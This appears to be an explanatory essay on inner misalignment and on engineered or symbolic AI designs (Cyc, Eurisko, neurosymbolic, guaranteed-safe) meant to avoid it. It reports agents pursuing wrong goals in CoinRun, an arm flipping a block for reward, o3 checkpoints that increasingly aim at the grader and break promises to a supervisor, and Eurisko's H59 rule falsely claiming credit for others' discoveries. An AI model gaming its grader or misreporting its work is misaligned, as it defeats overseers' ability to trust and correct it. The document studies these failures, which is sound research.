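# Engineered and modular AI designs as ways to avoid inner misalignment

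## How trained systems acquire unknown objectives, and where engineered designs intervene

Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the objective developers use to train an AI system and the goal the trained system pursues. It is mainly a concern with end-to-end training, the method behind today's large AI models, because nobody writes the resulting system's goal or can yet reliably determine it by inspecting the system. Some researchers propose avoiding the problem by building AI from symbolic rules, readable code, narrow modules, imitations of human reasoning, or models of the world that a computer can use to prove a plan safe. The standing objection is that general competence has come from end-to-end training and may not be achievable without it.

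### A score and a search

In machine learning, a person specifies a score and a search finds the steps that the program follows, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes those steps. The search adjusts the parameters of a neural network, which are the adjustable numbers in a very large formula. A big language model has many billions of them. Developers start with random values, run the network on examples and compute the score. They then use calculus to find whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have improved the score, adjust every parameter slightly in the better direction, and repeat the cycle many times. The score is called the training objective. For a language model, it is at first the accuracy of the model's guesses at the next word. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts and collects points for the results, it is the total number of points,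 or reward.

Training is end-to-end when developers adjust all the parameters together to improve one score, without designing the intermediate steps. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) describes this as a philosophy as much as a technique, in which every module must be differentiable and developers train the whole system together. The approach is appealing because a single scheme uses labels and rewards to train every part of the system.

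Training produces a machine whose workings no person wrote. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how its language model, Claude, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they produced 95. When researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Tracing such pathways took a few hours of human work even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation. Anthropic has since trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, so such systems are no longer entirely unreadable, but the translation is partial and still far from a reliable list of a system's goals.

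### Two objectives in one system

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because a human designer did the searching. Most image classifiers don't search internally either. But a network could learn to do so, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing among them. The training process and the trained network would then both be optimizers, each with its own objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta") and its goal the mesa-objective.

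A trained system's "learned objective" is the goal, if any, that it pursues, whether or not it stores that goal explicitly and searches for ways to reach it. Inner misalignment is a gap between the training objective and the learned objective, while outer misalignment is a gap between the training objective and what the developers wanted.

Hubinger and colleagues put the core of the difficulty into two lines. With the labels changed to match the terms above, they read:

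$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{train}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{learned}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here θ is the network's parameters and π is a policy, a rule that turns situations into actions. Training picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the training objective. If we assume for simplicity that the network plans perfectly, it picks the policy that scores best on its learned objective. The learned objective does not appear in the first expression, so training affects it only through the behaviour it produces. Two networks with different goals therefore get the same score if they behave the same way on the training examples.

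Why would a search over parameters ever turn up a network that does its own searching? The same authors offer a toy model. Suppose the world contains N kinds of situation, each calling for different behaviour, and training has a budget P of optimization power, which they measure by how many times a search can halve the space of candidates. A network that can do x units of optimization on the spot costs training f(x) units to build. Training must spread whatever is left across all N kinds, but the network can spend its whole x on the situation in front of it. Each situation therefore receives

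$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As an invented example, suppose training has 1,000 units of optimization to divide evenly among the kinds of situation a system will face, and producing a network that does 10 units of its own search in each situation uses up 500 of them. With one kind of situation, producing that network cuts the total optimization per situation from 1,000 units to 510, but with a thousand kinds, it raises the total from 1 to 10.5. The model leaves a great deal out, as its authors admit, and in 2019 they described their whole account as speculative. It still suggests a difficulty for anyone who wants a general system, because the more varied the tasks, the more training favors systems that plan for themselves.

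### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of a wrong learned goal uses the video game CoinRun, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. The coin is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents (networks that choose the character's moves from the pixels on the screen) with the coin always beside the right-hand wall. Then they moved the coin to random reachable spots. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

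A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why scores on such a test should be compared with a baseline. The trained agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The trained agent mostly hit the coin in passing, and its skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

"Go right" is only a hypothesis about what the agent had learned. "Go to the wall" would fit the same behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The agent reached such a wall 114 times and kept going every time. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates how well things are going, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Training on a single reward had therefore given the critic and the part that chooses actions different targets, both wrong, in the same run.

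Behaviour in training could not have revealed any of this, because "get the coin" and "go right" call for the same moves and earn the same reward on every training level. Which one the agent learns depends on which pattern the network and the training method favour, often the simpler one or the one that gives more frequent feedback. Sometimes the developers have not decided which objective they mean. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though the reward had not ranked colour above shape.

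Richer data does not always determine which objective a system learns. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay makes it clear from the data that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. A system whose objective is to press the button and one whose objective is to light the lamp will still press the button equally often, and training selects on that behavior.

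Langosco and colleagues reduced the CoinRun failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, which made the agents much better at going for it. This fix requires somebody to know which feature to vary. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out that countless features of the world stay fixed throughout any training run, such as the absence of a pandemic, and that a learned goal may depend on any of them.

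### Right score, wrong score

Shah and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization more exactly. It occurs when a system in a new situation still has the capabilities to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal. The capability condition distinguishes it from breakdown. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a breakdown. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner faithfully and did far worse than a random policy would have, although it could observe each penalty it received.

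Specification gaming is a different fault, in which the reward itself is badly specified. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. The reward a system earns usually distinguishes the two faults. The arm earned a high reward for flipping the block, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly on an objective that was well specified. Real cases can be harder to classify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop, and Shah and colleagues could not decide whether it had generalized badly from harmless questions or whether the people rating its answers had rewarded helpfulness over harmlessness.

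The experiments show that a system can be trained on a correct score, behave well in training, and still have the wrong goal. They do not establish how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues built many of their examples deliberately to display it, and Langosco and colleagues state that their agents do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

### A goal that varied training does not expose

Moving the coin works because the coin can be placed away from the wall. A grader is harder to separate from the task. In reinforcement learning on language models, the grader is the automated process that scores each output. A well-informed model may come to aim for a high score instead of what the grader was meant to measure. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the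 grader rewards scores well on every training example, however varied the examples are, so training does not penalize it.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, got round this by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each a little further on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents the grader favours some coding habit, say a compact way of building lists, and the developers favour its opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. With f for the habit, G for the grader and D for the developers, the measure is

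$$\text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows its developers. The two must conflict, because if the documents described only the grader, a model might adopt the grader's style just because it inferred that users would like it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

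The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports an honesty test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs for the task. The early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% when they said that the grader rewards honesty. For the late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

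This is good evidence about one training run. The tasks were mostly short programming exercises, the rise was uncertain on some of them, and the extra training on documents may have had side effects that nobody checked for broadly. The checkpoints are also not the o3 that OpenAI released. Reward-seeking is hard to classify as inner or outer misalignment, since a model that aims at the grader's verdict has learned something very close to the training objective, but not what the developers intended. Under either label, training produced the goal without anyone choosing it. The goal was partly visible even before the researchers altered any beliefs. In tests designed to tempt them, the early and late checkpoints wrote about graders in roughly 30% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in roughly 40%. A late checkpoint, asked for a random odd number, returned 4 because a stray block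 of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. But a model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, so Højmark and colleagues did not use its written reasoning as a measure.

### Where the designs intervene

Each engineered alternative takes some part of this process away from the search over parameters, and several do so by changing who writes the knowledge. In hand-built symbolic systems, people write the starting knowledge and the objective as explicit rules. One example is Eurisko, a 1980s program that revised its own rules of thumb. Proposals to build generally competent systems from readable code would keep the knowledge in programs that a person can inspect and edit, rather than in parameters. In neurosymbolic systems, people write rules or logic, and a neural network learns to recognize the things those rules refer to.

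Other designs train only a world model, a component that predicts what will happen, and leave people to state the goal separately. The guaranteed safe framework adds an outside check on the output, accepting only plans that come with a certificate showing they meet a formal safety specification. The certificate is evidence that a small trusted program can verify. Checking the plan has an advantage over checking the network because, as Hubinger and colleagues observed, there is no formal definition of "optimization" that a verifier could look for inside a network.

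The remaining proposals limit what a learned part can do. Modular designs give each part one narrow task. In the toy model above, this means a small N and less to gain from a part that plans for itself. Cognitive Emulation (CoEm), which the company Conjecture proposed in 2023, would restrict systems to human-like reasoning and limits. A related idea caps how much a learned part can compute before it must produce readable output, so that people or programs can judge each step.

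Four questions apply to all of them. What remains learned? What selects it? Could an unintended goal persist there unseen? What capability is lost?

The strong chess programs that Hubinger and colleagues discuss combine a search procedure written by engineers with learned judgments about which positions look promising. Only the judgments are learned, and training selects them for success at the game. They could still contain an unintended preference, because a learned estimate of the objective is a guess in positions unlike those in training. But the engineers wrote the search and the definition of winning, and anyone can read both. The design did not reduce capability, since these were the best chess programs in 2019. However, people can write down the rules of chess completely. Most of what people want a general AI to do has no such complete set of rules, so a designer must either write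 one or let the system learn it.

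## The bitter lesson and the record of hand-built AI

For most of AI's history, researchers tried to write down what a system needed to know. The best-known verdict on their work is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computer power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, by a large margin. If that holds for every kind of AI, anyone who replaces end-to-end training with readable, hand-designed parts will get a weaker system.

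### How the lesson works

In the pattern Sutton describes, researchers first build their own understanding of a problem into a program. The program improves, and the researchers enjoy seeing their ideas work. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold back further progress. A breakthrough then comes from people who instead scaled up learning or the search through many possibilities.

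Sutton's explanation is the falling price of computation. A research project lasts a few years, and researchers tend to plan as if computing power will stay the same, which makes adding knowledge look like almost the only way to improve. But if the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty, while a team of experts writes rules at much the same pace throughout. Researchers could in principle both add knowledge and use more computation, but Sutton argues that time spent on one is taken from the other, that people grow attached to their own approach, and that hand-written knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

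### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It relied on special hardware and a massive, deep search through possible moves. The result dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to capture human understanding of the game. Learning played little part in the win, since Deep Blue's engineers wrote its rules for judging a position by hand, with advice from grandmasters.

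Go took about 20 years longer than chess. Programmers had worked hard to use human knowledge to avoid search, and Sutton considers that effort irrelevant, or worse, once programs could search effectively at scale. In March 2016 AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. It combined search with neural networks trained on human games and then on games against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero (2017), used no human games and was stronger. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AlphaZero's improvement came from dropping the human knowledge.

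In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states and calculate which chain most probably produced the recorded sound. According to Sutton, the statistical methods won, and over the following decades they came to dominate language processing. Deep learning then relied on even less human knowledge and far more data.

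Early vision programs looked for edges, simple solids such as cylinders, or image features that people had designed. Deep networks replaced them. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet, a deep network, failed to include the right object in its top five guesses for about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

Sutton picked these cases himself and gives no scores for speech or vision, but wider evidence also supports his argument. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, which found that the papers strongly adhered to the essay's principles. However, what researchers publish depends on fashion as well as results.

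### Cyc

The longest test of hand-written knowledge is Cyc, which Doug Lenat, the creator of Eurisko, began in 1984. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, calls it the largest, best-known and most important attempt to have experts encode common sense by hand. The founding paper, *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), sought to address two weaknesses of the expert systems of the day, which applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. These systems failed on problems their builders had not foreseen, and entering their knowledge took enormous labour.

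Cyc contains knowledge that textbooks leave out because every reader already has it. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the examples that a person has to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. Lenat did not expect a machine to learn such things from text, because understanding text already requires this kind of knowledge. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", working out who "they" are requires some knowledge of police and demonstrators. Lenat's solution was to write a million axioms (statements that the program takes as given) by hand, which the program would use from the mid-1990s to learn the rest. Cyc is an unusually good test because its founder said in advance what should happen and roughly when.

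Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how the system infers that a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. Its axioms include that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, that a loved one's achievement makes people happy, and that happy people smile. The system assumes that the parent is not smiling, combines axioms until it reaches a contradiction, and concludes that the parent is smiling. Each axiom is only usually true, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. But anyone can read the whole chain and look up the source of every rule in it, which a trained network does not allow.

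By 1995 the project had taken a person-century of work and contained about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. By 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus, a team of about 50 had spent four decades and 2,000 person-years on tens of millions of assertions. Liu, in the critical history *Cyc*, puts the total at 30 million rules and the cost at $200 million. The pace hardly changed, from 10,000 axioms per person-year in the 1995 figures to 15,000 over the whole period by Liu's count. The counts may not be strictly comparable, but if Cyc had begun to learn on its own, the rate should have risen sharply. In *Cyc*, its progress report after five years, the team had envisaged a knowledge base of about 100 million axioms, which would take more than 6,600 person-years at 15,000 per person-year. Hiring more people did not help, because larger teams generally produced less in total.

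Reasoning over this knowledge was slow. Cyc began with a general method that could in principle handle any question, and the team added specialized reasoners for particular kinds of problem, such as balancing a chemical equation. Cyc had 20 of these by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat disclosed that the team had quietly switched off the general method about a decade earlier, after it had timed out on over a million queries in a row. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. When a new application proved too slow, the team asked human experts how they avoided the cumbersome reasoning, and often wrote another specialized reasoner. This resembles the pattern in Sutton's essay, in which each improvement needs another piece of human insight.

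In 1995, Lenat listed many uses for Cyc, including linking databases, catching records of employees hired before they were born, detecting that a writer who typed "sock" meant "dock", and helping with speech recognition and translation. In a later project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc searched for causal chains that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases, and researchers could check the chains' predictions against patient records. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work for financial firms in which Cyc flagged possible insider dealing because two people had once sat next to each other.

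But Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, credit much of the progress on Cyc's original uses to neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs, which are databases of things and their relations. Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, that it handled language less well than ChatGPT, and that it was often too slow. Liu concludes that there is no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it a magnificent experiment that showed the need to go beyond logic, but adds that he never managed to use it. Few outsiders could use it either. Chaudhri and colleagues note that the company restricted access and that the open version held only a small fraction of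 the knowledge. It is therefore hard to judge how well Cyc reasoned at its best, but the learning that Lenat expected from the mid-1990s plainly did not take over.

### Why hand-assembled systems stay narrow

Cyc's builders struggled to write down enough knowledge. Kristinn Thórisson, who spent a decade assembling large AI systems from separate programs, struggled instead to join the parts. *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (Thórisson, 2009) describes two of these systems. One let Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children, and the other was an automated radio host that learned not to interrupt its guests. His systems contained up to about 80 modules, most of them a few pages of code.

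Thórisson blames three limits. Manual labour caps the size of such a system. Its modules are poorly integrated, because they exchange data in formats that programmers fixed in advance, and their interactions become harder to understand as the system grows. It is also inflexible: the radio host could learn the timing of a conversation, but it could not rearrange its own modules to learn something its designers had not planned for. General intelligence seems to need functions that run through the whole system, such as attention, which controls what all the parts work on, or the ability to draw analogies between domains, and a programmer cannot simply add these as another module.

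The evidence is mostly one researcher's experience, but it includes a method that Thórisson and colleagues designed to help such systems grow. That method brought at best a linear improvement. Thórisson's remedy was to let systems generate their own code and organize their own structure from a small hand-written "seed". This would give up much of what makes a hand-built system attractive for safety, because no person would have designed the result. Thórisson wanted the components to be transparent and no bigger than a short function, but people might still not understand a whole system in which a machine had arranged hundreds of thousands of them.

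### What the record supports

People often conflate three claims: that general methods perform best, that nobody could write by hand what those methods learn, and that safer engineered designs therefore cannot compete.

The record strongly supports Sutton's claim about performance, although the word "general" needs qualifying. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), which points out that the convolutional networks behind the success in vision have human knowledge built into their structure. Engineers designed their first layers to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the network, collect and label the training examples, and design special chips. Brooks thinks the human effort has only moved to these tasks, and that an honest comparison would count the total cost, including electricity.

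Brooks is right that learning always depends on human design, but this does little to address the concern about unknown objectives. Designers can build in the assumption that a cat may appear anywhere in a picture, but that assumption doesn't define a cat, let alone specify the network's goals. Humans mostly supply structure and data, and the goals can still come from training. Brooks's forecast that slowing chip progress would make the approach impractical has also held up poorly, since companies kept increasing the computation they used by spending more.

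Sutton also doubts that large language models follow the lesson at all. He told Patel that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions to overtake them. Patel answered that developers could start with a language model and add that kind of learning. Developers have since done so on a growing scale, and the models have kept improving, so they have not reached the predicted plateau. If Sutton is right, the problem of unknown objectives gets harder, because the systems he has in mind would keep changing their parameters while in use, and a test of their goals at release would soon be out of date.

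All of this evidence concerns performance, such as games won, words recognized and pictures labelled. None of the contests measured what objective the winner had learned. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin would have passed a similar performance test on its training levels. *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019), another reply to Sutton, makes a related point in a passage quoted in *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, from the newsletter Dynamically Typed. It says that the score and the real aim coincide in vision and speech, but may not when the aim is as vague as "solving intelligence".

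There is weaker evidence that nobody could write by hand what these systems learn. Sutton asserts this because he thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and he says programmers should build in only the methods for discovering them. Cyc is the best evidence for this view, but it was a single project with one main formal language and a budget that is modest by the standards of today's AI companies. It shows that about 50 people could not do the job in 40 years. Lenat and Marcus make a more telling admission when they doubt that even English can express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. People know both but cannot write them down in a form a program could use. Chaudhri and colleagues argue that curated knowledge still works better than learning from data where the rules are already explicit, as in income tax, because users need accuracy and a way to check the answer.

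Neither claim implies that safer engineered designs cannot compete. The lesson is about where a system's knowledge comes from, and a system can learn its knowledge while people write its goal. AlphaZero, for example, learned how to judge positions but not what counts as winning. Similarly, in Sutton's own plan for an intelligent agent, the designer may choose any reward, and the agent learns its model of the world by seeing what happens, mostly without reference to reward. A proposal to train a world model and state the goal separately is therefore compatible with the lesson, unlike Cyc. But Sutton's agent also learns a policy and an estimate of how well things are going, and those were the parts that acquired wrong targets in CoinRun.

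Supporters of readable AI add that the essay's case for computation isn't limited to neural networks. A program that searches through millions of plans or candidate programs also gets better with more computation. Deep Blue is an example, as is the chess engine Stockfish, which was superhuman for years before it used a neural network. In Go, however, search became strong enough only when programs also learned to judge positions. A readable design therefore needs a way to turn extra computation into better judgment, which supporters don't provide by pointing to the role of search.

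Whether engineered systems can compete also depends on what buyers and governments want. We cannot infer from the history of chess and speech recognition how much performance a hospital would give up for a system whose reasoning it could audit.

### When machines do the hand-engineering

The bitter lesson depends on computation growing while human labour stays roughly fixed. AI systems that write code weaken this contrast, because more computation then provides more engineering labour. Patel suggested to Sutton that millions of automated researchers might make it sensible to return to hand-crafted solutions. Sutton was sceptical, because AlphaZero had done so well by learning from its own experience without another agent's expertise. But he also said that the lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and need not apply to the next 70 years.

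A project like Cyc, at two thousand person-years, would take a team of 50 people 40 years, but thousands of copies of a program might finish it quickly. Lenat and Marcus describe an early trial in which the Cyc team asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a question into Cyc's logical language. The question was whether the listener had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation amazed the team at first glance, but on a closer look it had the date, rather than the listener, touching the object, and several of its terms were wrong.

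Current models write formal code far better than GPT-3 did, but somebody still has to check it. A person who read one rule a minute would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, to read 30 million rules, and would still not know how they interact. Software can do some of the checking. For example, Cyc's tools alerted its staff when a new assertion seemed to contradict an old one. But a contradiction is easier to detect than a rule that is consistent with all the others and serves the wrong purpose. The AI that writes the code was also trained end to end. If it has an objective that nobody chose, it could write code that serves that objective, and people would have to find this in the code.

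## Objective gaming in hand-built symbolic systems

A symbolic rule may do something its designer did not want, even if people can read it. The best-known example comes from Eurisko, which Doug Lenat developed from 1976 onwards. Eurisko had no neural network and no end-to-end training. Lenat wrote its starting rules and the method for scoring them, and the program then wrote more rules. One of the new rules got almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to discoveries that other rules had made.

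### From AM to Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, for which Lenat received a doctorate in 1976. According to *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1980), AM began with about a hundred concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. One heuristic was to take any operation on two things of the same kind and study the case where both are the same thing. Applying this to multiplication gives squaring. Another was to look for inputs that lead to extreme results. Applying this to the divisors of a number picks out numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two.

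AM got as far as arithmetic and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but found little of value after that. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10% after the first 200 discoveries, and that AM began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which worked poorly for numbers. He decided that the next program should discover heuristics the way AM had discovered concepts, by modifying old ones and keeping those that worked.

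For years, Eurisko's attempts to modify its own heuristics gave terrible results. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper and the main account of the program, explains why. AM had defined each concept in a few lines of Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, so a small change to the code often produced another meaningful concept. A heuristic's IF and THEN parts could each run to more than a page, and a blind change to a page of code usually breaks it. Lenat therefore divided each heuristic among dozens of small, labelled slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the modified heuristics began to make sense. Short, labelled pieces also suit human readers, so the same design made Eurisko's rules readable and easy for the program to rewrite.

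### How the program ran

Eurisko stored everything it dealt with as a unit, a record with named slots for information such as the unit's definition, the person or heuristic that created it, and its Worth, a number from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics were also units, so one heuristic could examine and alter another in the same way it could examine and alter a mathematical concept.

Each broad topic, such as number theory or games, had an agenda of tasks, and each task had a rating and the reasons for doing it. The program took the top task and checked whether its reasons still held. It then gathered the heuristics attached to the task's concept or to more general concepts. If several heuristics applied, it favoured those that were more specific, ran faster or had a higher Worth. Afterwards it recorded the time spent and the units created, and could add follow-up tasks to the agenda.

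Lenat follows one attempt at self-improvement through this cycle. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic called for generalizing anything with such a record. H12 applied only when several conditions held together, so a third heuristic changed the "and" joining them to "or". The new version registered as potentially relevant much more often but was useful no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It tried them out cautiously, recorded how they did, and made two permanent.

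### H59

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, and its Worth soon reached 999. Lenat and colleagues at first could not see what was so good about it. After monitoring it, they found that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. According to Johnson, it did nothing else useful.

The paper gives no formula for Worth, so here is an invented one, as an illustration. Suppose every heuristic starts at 500. When a discovery that bears its name proves valuable, its Worth W rises by a tenth of the distance to 1,000. When one proves worthless, W falls by a tenth:

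$$W \to W + 0.1\,(1000 - W) \qquad \text{or} \qquad W \to 0.9\,W$$

A heuristic whose discoveries are valuable half the time keeps a Worth of around 500, because its gains and losses cancel. H59 signs only conjectures that already have a high Worth, so its own Worth never falls. It reaches 826 after 10 signatures, 939 after 20 and 999 after 60. If ten ordinary heuristics each make one valuable discovery a day, H59 gets credit for all ten and reaches 999 in six days.

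A high Worth would then have helped H59 further. Eurisko gave priority to high-Worth rules when choosing what to run, and the heuristic that led it to generalize H12 could also have picked H59 as a model for new rules.

Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, so they could have changed any rule Lenat added against false signatures. He reports that this kind of exploit was "particularly difficult" to prevent. He eventually put a small amount of code into a protected layer that the rest of the system could not modify. This probably reduced Eurisko's capability only a little, because Lenat had made the control loop editable so that Eurisko could improve it, but every attempt had produced bugs.

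Other rules failed without gaming the objective. One heuristic was that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, it was one of the first Eurisko chose to delete. Johnson mentions mutant heuristics that did little except trigger themselves again, which put the program into an endless loop. People could read all of these rules, but Eurisko ran them before anyone had checked them.

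### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko also exploited gaps in someone else's rule book, and in that case Lenat wanted it to. In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, each player has a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of warships. A ship has about 50 adjustable features and a fleet can contain up to 100 ships, so nobody can try every design. Battles need little tactical skill because the designs mostly decide who wins.

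Lenat described the game to Eurisko in 146 hand-written units and gave it a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. The program altered the design, simulated a battle between the old and new fleets, and tried to express the difference between winner and loser as a design rule. According to Johnson, it ran about 10,000 battles before the first tournament. The fleet gradually grew in number, and its ships became smaller and more heavily armoured.

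The final fleet had 96 ships, of which 75 were slow, armoured missile ships. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a game enthusiast's reconstruction, notes that their hulls were hollowed-out asteroids, which the rules made cheap. Most opponents still brought about 20 large ships. In a typical first exchange, Lenat lost 15 ships and the opponent lost 5, which left 81 against 15. After four exchanges the count was 46 to 1. Lenat won the tournament at San Mateo, California, in July 1981, although neither he nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before.

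Several features of the fleet made sense only under the tournament's rules. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Most ships carried a single laser only to absorb damage. The fleet also included a tiny, agile type of ship that enemies could hardly ever hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle could start again. After Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, the opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

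The organisers banned repairs and changed other rules for 1982, announcing the final version only about a week before the event. Many of Eurisko's designs became illegal, but some of its general heuristics still applied, such as one that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. Lenat won again, mostly with fast, unarmoured ships. According to Johnson, the organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, and he stayed away.

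Lenat acknowledged that the program had found unforeseen loopholes in a game, with little application to real navies. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) similarly argues that a program that experiments only in a simulation of Newtonian physics can rediscover Newton's laws but never relativity. Differences between the simulation and reality hardly matter in a tournament, but they matter a great deal if the simulation is supposed to represent the world, because a search for the best plan under the written rules will also find the places where the rules are wrong.

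### How much did the programs discover?

Lenat checked Eurisko's results roughly every 12 hours of running time, deleted heuristics he considered invalid, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He divided the credit for the first win 60/40 between himself and the program and thought neither could have won alone. He credited Eurisko with all the innovative designs but said it had missed the importance of some. This split is only an estimate, and he did not report what he could have achieved with a battle simulator and no heuristics.

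The runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, which is some evidence that a person could have found the main idea unaided. The title of national champion was also less exclusive than it sounds, since Hobby Pages lists three national contests that year with no play-off between the winners. But the second victory, under new rules and at short notice, is harder to attribute to one lucky design.

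For decades outsiders could not check Lenat's account of Eurisko, because he kept the code to himself and later said he had no copy. In 2023, after Lenat's death, the programmer White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the code had been found in a Stanford archive. seveno4's *EURISKO* explains how to run it under a revived version of its original Lisp system. Rerunning it can show what the heuristics do, but not which ones Lenat deleted or rewarded on the mornings before the tournament.

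The most detailed contemporary criticism comes from Ken Haase at MIT, who rebuilt Eurisko from Lenat's descriptions as a program called Cyrano. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, argues that a discovery program can keep going only if it can build further concepts from its new ones. AM's most important step did not meet this condition. A heuristic called CANONIZE looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length identical, and found one by replacing every item with the symbol T. A list of three apples and a list of three chairs both became T, T, T. Lenat recognized these lists as numbers and named them "Numbers". But CANONIZE could handle only a few kinds of change to a list's structure, and its output no longer had a structure of that kind, so it worked only once.

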